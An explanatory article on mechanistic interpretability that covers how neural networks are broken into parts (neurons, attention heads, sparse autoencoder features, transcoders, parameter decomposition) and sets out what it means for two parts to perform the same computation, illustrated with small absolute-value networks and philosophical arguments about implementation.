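# Breaking neural networks into parts and verifying that two parts perform the same computation

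## What it means to break a neural network into parts

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers divide the network into parts and work out what each part computes. They usually compare this to reverse engineering, where a programmer takes a compiled program (a long file of machine instructions) and reconstructs something like the source code. Unlike a compiled program, however, a neural network never had source code. As Chris Olah, who started much of this work, explains in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, engineers set a training objective and training turns it directly into numbers, with no readable stage in between. Researchers therefore have no original to compare a finished explanation with, so they have to check it against the network itself.

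Researchers have made less progress in checking explanations of neural networks than in producing them. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that different methods use incompatible measures of success, and that papers often show hand-picked examples without reporting failures.

### A very small network

Take a network with one input, a number x, and two neurons. Neuron A multiplies x by 1 and neuron B multiplies it by −1. Each then outputs its result if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs. For x = 3, A gives 3 and B gives 0; for x = −3, A gives 0 and B gives 3. Either way the answer is 3, and in general the network computes the absolute value:

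$$|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

The multipliers are the network's weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the network is in use. The values that A and B produce are activations, which change with every input. A neuron is a unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, in this case "replace negatives with zero". A layer is a row of neurons working side by side, and a deep network stacks layers so that each one works on the results of earlier layers. Large language models do the same kind of arithmetic with billions of weights.

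### Transformers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. At the start, each list holds numbers that represent its token. Every layer reads the lists, computes something from them, and adds its result to the numbers already there. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token.

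The running total on the pads is the residual stream. If h₀ is the starting content, the stream after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

where Attn and MLP are the amounts that the two halves of each layer add. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, which analysts mostly fold into the neighbouring weights.) The MLP half consists of ordinary neurons and works on each pad separately. The attention half moves information between pads. It consists of several attention heads, and each head computes how strongly the current token should draw on itself and on each earlier one, then adds a correspondingly weighted mix of their information to the current pad.

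Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the attention heads in a layer are independent of one another. The usual description of a transformer stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into blocks, one per head, gives the same output as a sum with one term for each head. A head is therefore a natural candidate for a part, because its contribution to the residual stream is a separate quantity that one can write down or remove. Its effect on the final answer is not separate in the same way, because later layers depend nonlinearly on the total.

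### Features, circuits and superposition

Neurons are the obvious parts to break a network into, and sometimes they are good ones. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in an image classifier called InceptionV1 that each respond to curves at a particular angle, in families that together cover the full circle. It also describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Neurons that respond to several different things make a network very hard to understand. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections.

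Researchers therefore often work with features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a fixed weighted combination of neurons. This definition leaves open which properties count. Olah notes in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that if any function of the input counts as a feature, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", which seems wrong. If only properties that humans can name count, the definition excludes anything the network has learned that people have no word for.

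Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving features directions that overlap slightly. An n-dimensional space can hold only n perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. In a suggestive example from InceptionV1, one layer has a neuron dedicated to cars, which detects wheels at the bottom of its window and car windows at the top. The next layer spreads "car" across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish the two as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition has not been established for large language models, since neurons can acquire several meanings for other reasons. This is partly why the choice of parts remains in dispute.

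A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out one task. The standard example in language models is a circuit that continues a repeated pattern. Given the tokens A B C A B, the model should predict C. One attention head copies information about each token onto the pad of the next token, so the pad for C contains information about B. At the second B, a head in a later layer matches B to that information on C's pad and raises the probability of C as the next token. Elhage and colleagues named the later head an induction head.

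### Ablation and activation patching

Watching activations shows what a part correlates with. To learn what the part does, researchers change it and see what happens to the output.

Ablation removes a part's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. In the absolute-value network, setting A to zero changes the answer for 3 from 3 to 0 but doesn't change the answer for −3, so A handles the positive numbers. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, B outputs 3 when the network runs on −3, and inserting that 3 into a run on 5 raises the output from 5 to 8.

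The patching result is sound evidence that B feeds the output. But patching also made both neurons active at once, a state that no input could produce. This causes no problem in a network this small, but in a large one, later layers may respond to such a state in ways that are poor evidence of how the network normally operates.

### Where the programme came from

People had looked inside neural networks for decades, but the present programme of studying circuits dates from *Zoom In*. In it, Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they labelled speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits that people can understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They modelled the list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

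Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to language models. They studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, when GPT-3 already had 96 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block. They called the lack of MLP blocks a major weakness of the work.

Olah's 2022 note compares a neural network to a compiled program. The weights correspond to the program file, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the computer's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a single variable. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the size of the input, so nobody can understand a large network by going through what it does case by case. Programmers avoid the same problem by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. The weights are also a finite description, but understanding a weight requires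 knowing what the activations on either side of it represent, just as understanding y = x + 5 requires knowing what x and y are. People therefore need to divide the activations into pieces that they can understand one at a time.

The argument shows why a decomposition would be useful, but it doesn't guarantee that a network has one or that the pieces a researcher finds are the right ones.

### Three relations to check

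To test a claim that part of a network is responsible for a behaviour, researchers check whether the behaviour depends on that part. For example, when researchers ablated induction heads in small attention-only transformers, the models became worse at using earlier text to predict what comes next.

**Description against part.** A part may well matter to the network and still be mislabeled. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that "curve detector" neurons do detect curves. They generated images that excite a neuron as strongly as possible, and these showed curves. They collected the photographs that excite it most, tested it on artificial curves, and rotated images to see the response pass from one neuron in the family to the next. They read a curve-detecting procedure off the incoming weights, looked at which later neurons use the result, and set weights by hand to carry out the same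 procedure. A follow-up article, *Curve Circuits* (2021), compares the handmade neurons with the natural ones on synthetic curves and finds that they respond approximately alike across a range of sizes and angles. This work is unusually thorough for a single kind of neuron, but, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge, some rare image unrelated to curves might also activate these neurons.

When two parts look alike, we can check whether they compute the same thing. *Zoom In* gives an example of how this check can go wrong. Suppose one network has a neuron that detects fur texture and another has a neuron that detects the bodies of dogs. Their activations would rise and fall together on ordinary photographs because dogs have fur. This high correlation would suggest a match, but a photograph of a fur coat would activate only the fur neuron. The same question comes up when a researcher trains a simple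 module to replace a complicated one, and when two separately trained language models solve the same task.

Comparing one part with another is the least developed of these. In 2020, Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they had only anecdotal evidence that the same features form in different networks. Six years later, the evidence has improved less than one might expect. Barez and colleagues report that the case for networks converging on the same internal representations rests mostly on similarity measures, and that recent studies have found those results fragile. They also propose five dimensions for evaluating work in the field, but none directly measures whether two parts perform the same computation. The closest is stability, which includes comparing the features or circuits that one method finds when researchers rerun it with different random seeds. Sun and Toneva (2026) argue in *Tracking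 Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field has no precise notion of what makes an interpretation valid, which makes it hard to say when two networks share one.

### Why a convincing description is not enough

A clear and plausible description can still be wrong. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers often show that their results are understandable but pay less attention to whether those results match the mechanism, which rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

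Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) go further in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, arguing that if the field aims to break models into meaningful parts, then "verifying that two such parts implement the same computation is a prerequisite". Their reasoning seems to be roughly that researchers usually have to break up a network by replacing something in it, whether they rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of features or train a simpler module to imitate the layer. What they then learn is strictly about the replacement, and it applies to the original network only if the replacement computes what the original computed.

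A substitute can match a network's numbers on test data without performing the same computation. For example, the rule "output x" matches the absolute-value network on every positive number but fails on every negative one. If someone tested this rule only on positive numbers, it would score perfectly, and anyone who studied it would wrongly conclude that the network leaves its input unchanged. Similarly, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say that a decomposition can use heuristics to reproduce activations almost perfectly, and so be a different algorithm from the network's own. They propose a measure that compares weights directly, but it works only for a special class of networks.

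"Prerequisite" is probably too strong for some purposes. A researcher who ablates a head and sees a behaviour vanish has learned something even if no one ever compares that head with another, and people who only want an intervention that works may need little more. The word seems about right for claims about what a network computes, as opposed to where it computes it.

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still respond differently when a neuron is ablated. Suppose one network computes the absolute value of x with two neurons, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Another has a residual stream and a single neuron, and computes x + 2·max(0, −x). Its neuron adds nothing to 3 and adds 6 to −3, so the output is 3 in both cases, as it is in the two-neuron network. If we ablate the neuron that handles negative numbers in each network and input −3, the two-neuron network outputs 0 and the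 one-neuron network outputs −3. Whether the two perform "the same computation" depends on what the phrase means, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues grant that this is partly a matter of philosophical debate.

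## Stating what "the same computation" means

Two parts of a network can be the same in at least five senses, and evidence for one sense may not support another. Four small examples are enough to distinguish these senses. ReLU(x) means max(0, x).

- The split network is the two-neuron absolute value from before, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).
- The rescaled network is ReLU(2x)/2 + ReLU(−x).
- The one-neuron network is 2·ReLU(x) − x, a mirror image of the earlier one-neuron example. The −x reaches the output by a direct path.
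- The lookup table has two entries, 3 for x = −3 and 2 for x = 2. For anything else it returns −1.

| | x = −3 | x = 2 | x = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split | 0 + 3 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Rescaled | 0/2 + 3 = 3 | 4/2 + 0 = 2 | 10/2 + 0 = 5 |
| One-neuron | 2·0 + 3 = 3 | 2·2 − 2 = 2 | 2·5 − 5 = 5 |
| Lookup table | 3 | 2 | −1 |

### Five grades of sameness

1. Same outputs on a dataset: f(x) = g(x) for every x in some chosen set D.
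2. Same outputs on all inputs (functional equivalence): f(x) = g(x) for every x that the parts could receive.
3. Same weights up to symmetry: reordering or rescaling neurons turns one set of weights into the other.
4. Corresponding intermediate steps (mechanistic equivalence): some pairing of the internal values exists such that matching changes to both parts always give equal outputs.
5. Same algorithm at a chosen level of description: both parts carry out the steps of one stated procedure, whatever else goes on inside them.

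If D contains only −3 and 2, all four examples agree on D. For independently trained networks, researchers have usually observed agreement only on a dataset. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes functional equivalence among such networks as routine, although nobody has tested two language models on every possible text.

The lookup table no longer qualifies once the claim covers all inputs. The other three give the same output for every input. The one-neuron network, for instance, gives 2x − x = x for positive x and 0 − x = −x for negative x. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use a slightly looser definition, in which two models are equivalent if one function is a positive multiple of the other, so |x| and 2|x| count as the same. They also write that their measure verifies whether two sub-networks "execute identical internal logic". This is an overstatement,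 because their definition depends only on the functions, and the split and one-neuron networks satisfy it while working differently inside.

For weights, the relevant fact about ReLU is that for any c > 0,

$$\frac{\text{ReLU}(cx)}{c} = \text{ReLU}(x)$$

Setting c = 2 turns the split network into the rescaled one. Reordering and rescaling cannot add a second neuron to the one-neuron network, so that network fails this grade. Comparing raw weights without accounting for symmetry can make identical computations look different. The split network's weights, listed incoming then outgoing, are (1, −1, 1, 1). Swapping the two neurons gives (−1, 1, 1, 1). The cosine similarity between the lists (1 for lists pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) is 0, although the computation is unchanged. Anyone using this grade has to list the symmetries they allow. If every change that preserves the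 function counts as a symmetry, this grade is the same as functional equivalence.

To compare intermediate steps, we have to intervene. As before, ablation distinguishes the one-neuron network from the other two. When we set the neuron for positive numbers to zero, an input of 2 gives −2 in the one-neuron network and 0 in the split and rescaled networks. At x = −3, the same ablation doesn't change any network's output, because the neuron is already at zero, but patching still distinguishes the one-neuron network. If we copy the neuron's value from a run on 2 into a run on −3, the split network gives 2 + 3 = 5, the rescaled network gives 4/2 + 3 = 5, and the one-neuron network gives 2·2 + 3 = 7.

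We gave each network its own value from the run on 2 because a 1 in the split network corresponds to a 2 in the rescaled one. With these values, both networks output 4 at −3. If we had set the neuron to 1 in both, the outputs would have been 4 and 3.5, and we might have wrongly concluded that the two networks work differently.

Computer scientists have their own versions of this grade. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Algorithms, equivalence of* covers relations that compare only results and others that also compare the "history of the computation". *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are roughly records of the steps a program takes. Under this definition, some differently written programs count as the same algorithm.

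The last grade depends on the level of description someone picks. The split, rescaled and one-neuron networks all run the same algorithm if the level is "return the absolute value of the number". If the level is "separate the positive part from the negative part, then add them", the one-neuron network doesn't seem to run that algorithm. The table below compares each example with the split network, pairing internal values neuron by neuron.

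| Compared with the split network | Outputs on −3 and 2 | Outputs on all inputs | Weights up to symmetry | Steps | Algorithm "separate by sign, then add" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rescaled | same | same | same | same | same |
| One-neuron | same | same | different | different | different |
| Lookup table | same | different | different | different | different |

Some grades imply others. Parts with the same weights up to symmetry have corresponding steps (if the pairing allows for the same symmetries), parts whose steps correspond on all inputs have the same outputs on all inputs, and parts with the same outputs on all inputs agree on any dataset. The converses are all false. The lookup table and the one-neuron network are counterexamples to two of them. For the third, we can split a neuron of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) in half to get ReLU(x)/2 + ReLU(x)/2 + ReLU(−x). The new network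 has three neurons instead of two, so the weights can't match, but the steps correspond if we treat the two halves as a unit.

Running the same algorithm does not fit into this chain. Corresponding steps guarantee the same algorithm only if the algorithm's description mentions nothing beyond those steps, and the same algorithm guarantees equal outputs only at the level of detail at which the description specifies them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small ReLU network that decides whether two pairs of items are both matched or both mismatched, where an output of 0 or below means "yes". Doubling the output changes every positive number but none of the answers, so the doubled network runs the same algorithm if the description specifies outputs only as yes or no.

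### The case against a single definition

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise equivalence relation on programs captures when two of them express the same algorithm, as opposed to just computing the same function. The logician Richard Shore had asked for such a relation, and having one correct relation would be more convenient than having five. An equivalence relation requires that everything is the same as itself, that if A is the same as B, then B is the same as A, and that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C.

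People disagree about when two procedures perform the same computation. Euclid's method, which finds the largest number that divides two others, has a subtraction version and a division version. Starting from 6 and 21, the subtraction version goes through (6, 15), (6, 9), (6, 3) and (3, 3) before it outputs 3. The division version replaces 21 by its remainder after division by 6, reaches (3, 6) in one step, and outputs 3. The subtraction version is slower, but a child who can't divide could still run it. Most mathematicians nevertheless call both "the Euclidean algorithm", though they usually mean the division version and Euclid wrote down the subtraction version.

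Even one person will judge whether two programs perform the same computation differently for different purposes. Suppose program Q turns an input into a long string, and program P reads that string. We can run Q once and store the string, which is fast but takes a lot of memory. Or we can rerun Q each time P needs a character, which takes little memory but much more time. These are different algorithms for someone with a strict memory limit, but the difference may be an implementation detail for someone with a big computer.

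In their last argument, the person and the purpose stay the same. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion (putting each paper into its place among those already sorted), and then merging the stacks in pairs. This is the standard algorithm mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort, a different standard algorithm, if a single stack holds every paper. Making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to create a new algorithm. But enough of these changes turn mergesort into insertion sort, so "the same algorithm" apparently breaks the rule about A, B and C. One could save the rule by declaring that any two programs joined by a chain of small changes are the same, but then mergesort and insertion sort would count as the same.

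For neural networks, the arguments from disagreement and purpose show that there are several relations, but each can still be precise. Having the same outputs, whether on a dataset or on all inputs, is an equivalence relation. So is having the same weights up to reordering and rescaling, because we can undo and combine these operations. Having corresponding steps is also an equivalence relation if we can undo and combine the permitted pairings.

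The sorting argument is harder to dismiss, but it depends on a judgement ("not really different") that has no cut-off. Blass and colleagues discuss a relation that does have one, behavioural equivalence, which requires two programs to have the same states, the same starting states and the same rule for moving from one state to the next. Any change to these, however small, makes a new algorithm, so the chain breaks at the first such change. They reject behavioural equivalence as an answer to Shore because it is too strict, since it treats the two versions of Euclid's method as different algorithms. That is a good objection if the aim is to capture how people use the word "algorithm", but comparing two pieces of a network doesn't require that.

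When a comparison allows some error, small differences can add up across a chain of comparisons. Suppose we call two outputs the same when they differ by at most 0.05. Then 1.00 is the same as 1.04, and 1.04 is the same as 1.08, but 1.00 and 1.08 differ by 0.08. A researcher who shows that a substitute is close to a layer, and that a simplified substitute is close to the first substitute, still needs to compare the simplified one with the layer.

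The natural reply to Blass and colleagues is that sameness relative to a purpose is enough, and they more or less grant this. They expect any worthwhile notion of sameness to suit some specific purpose, and they call the "global, all-purpose notion" of sameness "pie in the sky". Sun and Toneva, who study whether two networks share an interpretation, reach a similar position. They tie "interpretation" to a chosen level of computational abstraction because they found that leaving the level out leads to pathological definitions of equivalence.

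Because sameness is relative to the level of description, someone can choose a level so coarse that all computations count as the same. "Take a number and return a number" describes all four examples, including the lookup table. A claim that two parts share an algorithm is informative only if the description excludes some other way of producing the same outputs.

### When the mapping is too free

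The comparison table has the one-neuron network failing to match the split network's steps. That verdict depends on pairing neurons with neurons. Call the one-neuron network's neuron p and the value on its direct path s, so that p = ReLU(x), s = −x, and the output is 2p + s. Now define q = p + s. This q always equals ReLU(−x), and

$$2p + s = p + (p + s) = p + q$$

Written in terms of p and q, this network is the same as the split network, and the match holds even when we intervene. On input −3, p = 0, s = 3 and q = 3. To raise p to 2 while holding q at 3, we have to lower s to 1. The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the split network. So the two networks are mechanistically equivalent if the rules allow a mixture of a neuron and a direct path to count as a single quantity.

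Trained networks often spread one quantity over many neurons, so we can't forbid mixtures of neurons, although that would be simplest. Geiger and colleagues report this in a network trained on the matched-or-mismatched task. Earlier work had failed to find the expected steps in sets of individual neurons, but rotating the space of activations, which replaces each neuron with a weighted mixture of neurons, revealed them. We therefore have to allow some mappings between a part's activations and the quantities in a description, but if we allow too many, the claim that the part performs the described computation becomes empty.

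Philosophers faced this problem decades ago when they asked what it takes for a physical object to implement a computation. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to a table. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) illustrates the argument with a rock. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stretches and treat each as a distinct state. Take an automaton that alternates between states A and B. If we label the first, third, fifth and seventh stretches A and the rest B, the rock has gone through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. We could label the stretches to match any other sequence in the same way.

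In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar because some pattern of molecule movements in it had the right structure.

The usual conclusion is that matching up states isn't enough for implementation; hardly anyone accepts that rocks do word processing. Most of the later work proposes restrictions on the matching. Chalmers goes through several, and he is unusually willing to show where his own proposals fail.

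He first requires that the transitions support counterfactuals, meaning that if the object were in a state that counts as A, it would move to one that counts as B under any normal circumstances. This must hold for every line of the automaton's table, including those that never came up. Putnam's rock fails this requirement because slightly different weather could have sent it into some other state. But an object can meet it for any automaton that takes no input if it contains a clock, which reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial, which stays where it is put.

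So Chalmers adds inputs and outputs. Imagine two machines, one that outputs 0 for every number and a prime-tester that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 regardless. They are functionally equivalent but do different things inside. Yet if the first machine has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it still counts as implementing the prime-tester. Every history of inputs leaves it in a different state, so we can do the prime-testing ourselves and label each state with the one the prime-tester would have been in.

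The most important requirement is structure within a state. Chalmers requires the state to have several components, each located in a separate region of the object, and every combination of their values has to lead to the right next values. A contrived mapping can still meet this requirement in principle, but each component then needs a record of all the others. With three components, the records triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. Chalmers admits that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves its data around. Distributed features in neural networks raise the same difficulty.

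The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes other restrictions:

- Jack Copeland objects to mappings constructed after the fact, where someone picks the computation first and then slices up the object to fit.
- Peter Godfrey-Smith requires the physical states that count as one computational state to be physically similar.
- Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini require each of those physical states to reveal exactly as much about the rest of the computation as the computational state does. Suppose a rock warms in the sun and we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1. The exact temperature tells us how far along the sequence we are, and a bare 0 or 1 doesn't, so this mapping fails.

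Searle thought that a tighter definition could probably block the result about walls but would miss the deeper point that people assign computational states to physical things rather than discover them there. Chalmers accepts a weak form of this. An observer may choose which description to ask about, but whether the object fits that description is objective. In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues that even if everything implements everything in some sense, a claim about implementation can be as non-trivial as one could reasonably want, relative to a specific way of regarding the system.

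For comparing parts of a network, it seems enough to say that two parts perform the same computation under a given way of interpreting them, provided we specify that interpretation. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, such as linear ones. They connect the old triviality arguments to a recent result that any neural network implements any algorithm if the translations are unrestricted.

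### A template for a testable claim

A claim that two parts perform the same computation needs five entries before anyone can test it.

We first specify the two parts and their boundaries. If we leave the direct path out of the one-neuron network, the remaining part computes 2·ReLU(x) instead of the absolute value.

The second entry is the inputs covered, which may be a list, a kind of text, or everything the part could receive. The third is the grade of sameness. For corresponding steps, this entry includes the interventions to try, since an ablation at x = −3 would have missed a difference that appears at x = 2. For a shared algorithm, it includes the description of that algorithm.

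The fourth entry is the set of permitted mappings. Following Copeland, researchers should ideally fix these before the test. If they have to fit a mapping to data, they should then test it on inputs and interventions that they didn't use to fit it. Otherwise a good score may reflect the labelling, as it did for the prime-tester.

The last entry is the maximum error allowed, either on average or in the worst case. A substitute that is exact on 9,999 inputs and off by 100 on one other has an average error of 0.01 but a worst-case error of 100.

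The table below fills in the template for the running example, with zero error tolerated in every row. Patching may change one or both of the split network's neurons, and it makes the matching change in the other network. The last two rows differ only in the permitted mapping.

| Parts | Inputs | Grade of sameness | Permitted mapping | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split network, lookup table | −3 and 2 | Outputs | None needed | True |
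| Split network, lookup table | All real numbers | Outputs | None needed | False: 5 and −1 at x = 5 |
| Split network, rescaled network | All real numbers | Steps, under patching | Reorder neurons, rescale by a positive number | True |
| Split network, one-neuron network with its direct path | All real numbers | Steps, under patching | Reorder neurons, rescale by a positive number | False: 5 and 7 after patching from 2 into −3 |
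| Split network, one-neuron network with its direct path | All real numbers | Steps, under patching | Any invertible linear mixture of the neuron and the direct path | True |

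## Choosing the parts

Anyone who fills in the template must first name the parts. Neurons and attention heads are already defined by the network's architecture, while sparse autoencoder features, transcoders and weight components are learned in a second round of training and may reflect the training method as much as the network.

### Neurons and attention heads

We don't have to search for a transformer's neurons and attention heads, and together they account for nearly everything its layers compute. We can find out what one does by reading its weights or ablating it. But a single computation can span several neurons or heads.

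In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give an example from a small, four-layer language model. Many language models have a "previous token head", which attends mostly to the token just before the current one, and one head in this model's second layer fits that description best. But when they split the layer's attention weights into components, the two largest components favoured recent tokens in several heads at once. None of the components they found in the layer's query and key weights (the weights that determine where a head attends) was confined to one head. Treating that single head as the part would therefore have captured only some of the mechanism.

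Neurons with several unrelated meanings, like the one in *Zoom In*, persuaded much of the field for several years to look for other parts.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a vector of activations x as a sum of a few features from a long list, called a dictionary. It first computes how active each feature is, then adds up the features' directions in those amounts:

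$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b$$

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the b terms are constants that training also sets. In the original form of the method, training minimises

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which penalises differences between x and its copy. The second is the sparsity loss, which penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Many newer SAEs drop the second term and keep only the largest activities.

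Take x = (3, 4) and a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Activities of 3, 4 and 0 reproduce x exactly, and so do activities of 0, 0 and 5. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training pushes the SAE toward the second. That solution is right if the network has a feature along (0.6, 0.8). But suppose the network represents "red" along the first direction and "square" along the second, and the SAE has added the third for red squares. The losses are the same, so training still pushes the SAE toward using the third direction. The loss is lower for shorter descriptions of activations, whether or not the network uses the same units.

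An SAE's copy of the activations is also never perfect, and nobody knows what the error contains. In a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with the copy from one of the best SAEs of the time usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. For GPT-4, using an SAE with 16 million features reduced performance to about that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. Tracing a circuit requires SAEs at several layers, which can make the predictions even worse.

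Measuring the reconstruction error and ablating a feature are easier than showing that a feature with a sensible label reflects anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. One control is to run the same method on an untrained copy of the network and check whether the labels look any worse.

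### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, but it doesn't explain how the network computed them. A transcoder imitates the computation. It has the same form as an SAE, but it reads the input of an MLP block and learns to produce the block's output:

$$L = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

Here ŷ is the transcoder's output. Each feature reads one fixed direction and writes another, so researchers can estimate how one feature affects a later one by checking whether the direction the first writes lines up with the direction the second reads. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also write to several later layers, which shortens circuits where the network repeats the same information at every layer.

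Transcoders leave out attention, which researchers have to handle separately, and they don't directly describe the network's own weights. But a transcoder is meant to reproduce the output of an MLP block, so we can run both on the same input and compare the results. However, a set of transcoders can score well by compensating for one another's errors instead of copying their layers.

### Whether learned features are the network's own units

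Training an SAE twice on the same network can produce different sets of features. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each had only 30% of their features in common. This suggests that the network doesn't have one true set of features, since both SAEs ought to have found it.

The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes. The larger ones contained some features that the smaller ones had missed entirely, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. But many features in the larger dictionaries were combinations of simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for instance, broke down into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". There is therefore little reason to treat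 either the small dictionary or the large one as the list of basic units.

Transcoders behave in the same way. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features on the same model, and the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the number available. When they matched features by the direction each one writes, 57% of the smaller transcoder's features had more than one match in the larger one, which suggests that the extra capacity went largely into splitting existing features. In the extreme case, a transcoder could memorise the training data by giving every text its own feature, without finding any reusable pattern.

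The features can still be useful to someone who wants to detect a topic or steer a model, and who may not care which of several dictionaries they use. But the existence of several possible dictionaries undermines claims of the form "this network represents these features". An SAE supports at most a claim about a network together with one particular dictionary, and the first entry in the template should name that dictionary.

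### Parameter decomposition

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed splitting up the weights instead of the activations. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. They argue that a single direction in the space of all the weights carries this fact, and they treat the weights along that direction as one part. Removing that part shouldn't change the output when the input has nothing to do with the sky.

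For example, the two-neuron absolute-value network has incoming weights of 1 for neuron A and −1 for neuron B, or (1, −1). We can split these into (1, 0) + (0, −1). On an input of 3, the second piece only makes B's input negative, and B outputs 0 with or without it, so we can remove any amount of that piece. On −3, the same is true of the first piece, so the network needs only one piece for each input. We could also split the weights into (1, −2) + (0, 1). The network still needs only the first piece for an input of 3, but it needs both for −3, because the first piece alone gives an output of 6 instead of 3. Parameter decomposition favors the first split because it uses fewer pieces per input.

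In a large network, the recent versions of the method write each weight matrix as a sum of simple components plus a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Component c reads the direction v_c from the incoming activations and writes the direction u_c. A matrix may have more components than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A second network, trained at the same time, estimates each component's causal importance g_c for each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). Training then multiplies each component by a mask:

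$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

A needed component always keeps its full strength, while a removable one can have any strength between nothing and full. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the version that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues published in April 2026, minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

$$L = \beta_1 L_{\text{adv}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{stoch}} + \beta_3 L_{\text{imp}} + \beta_4 L_{\text{freq}} + \beta_5 L_{\Delta}$$

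- L_stoch chooses the r_c at random and measures how far the masked network's predictions are from the original's. The measure is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical.
- L_adv takes the same measurement, but an optimiser searches for the r_c that do the most damage.
- L_imp adds up |g_c|^p over all components and averages over tokens, which keeps down the number of components that each token needs. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so that the term gradually comes closer to a simple count.
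- L_freq is the sum of s_c log₂(1 + s_c) over all components, divided by the number of tokens, where s_c is the total of |g_c|^p over the tokens. It charges extra for components that many tokens need. Before the division, one component that 8 tokens need costs 8 log₂ 9, or about 25.4. Two components that 4 tokens each need cost about 18.6 together. This gives training a reason to separate two unrelated jobs that share a component.
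- L_Δ is the average squared size of the entries of Δ, and it makes the components add up to the original weights.

The masks test partial removals because removing all the unneeded components together is too easy a test. In the absolute-value network, for example, we could add two more pieces that cancel, (5, 0) and (−5, 0). Removing both changes nothing, but removing only the second raises A's output on an input of 3 from 3 to 18. A decomposition that treats both pieces as unneeded therefore fails when the masks remove only one of them.

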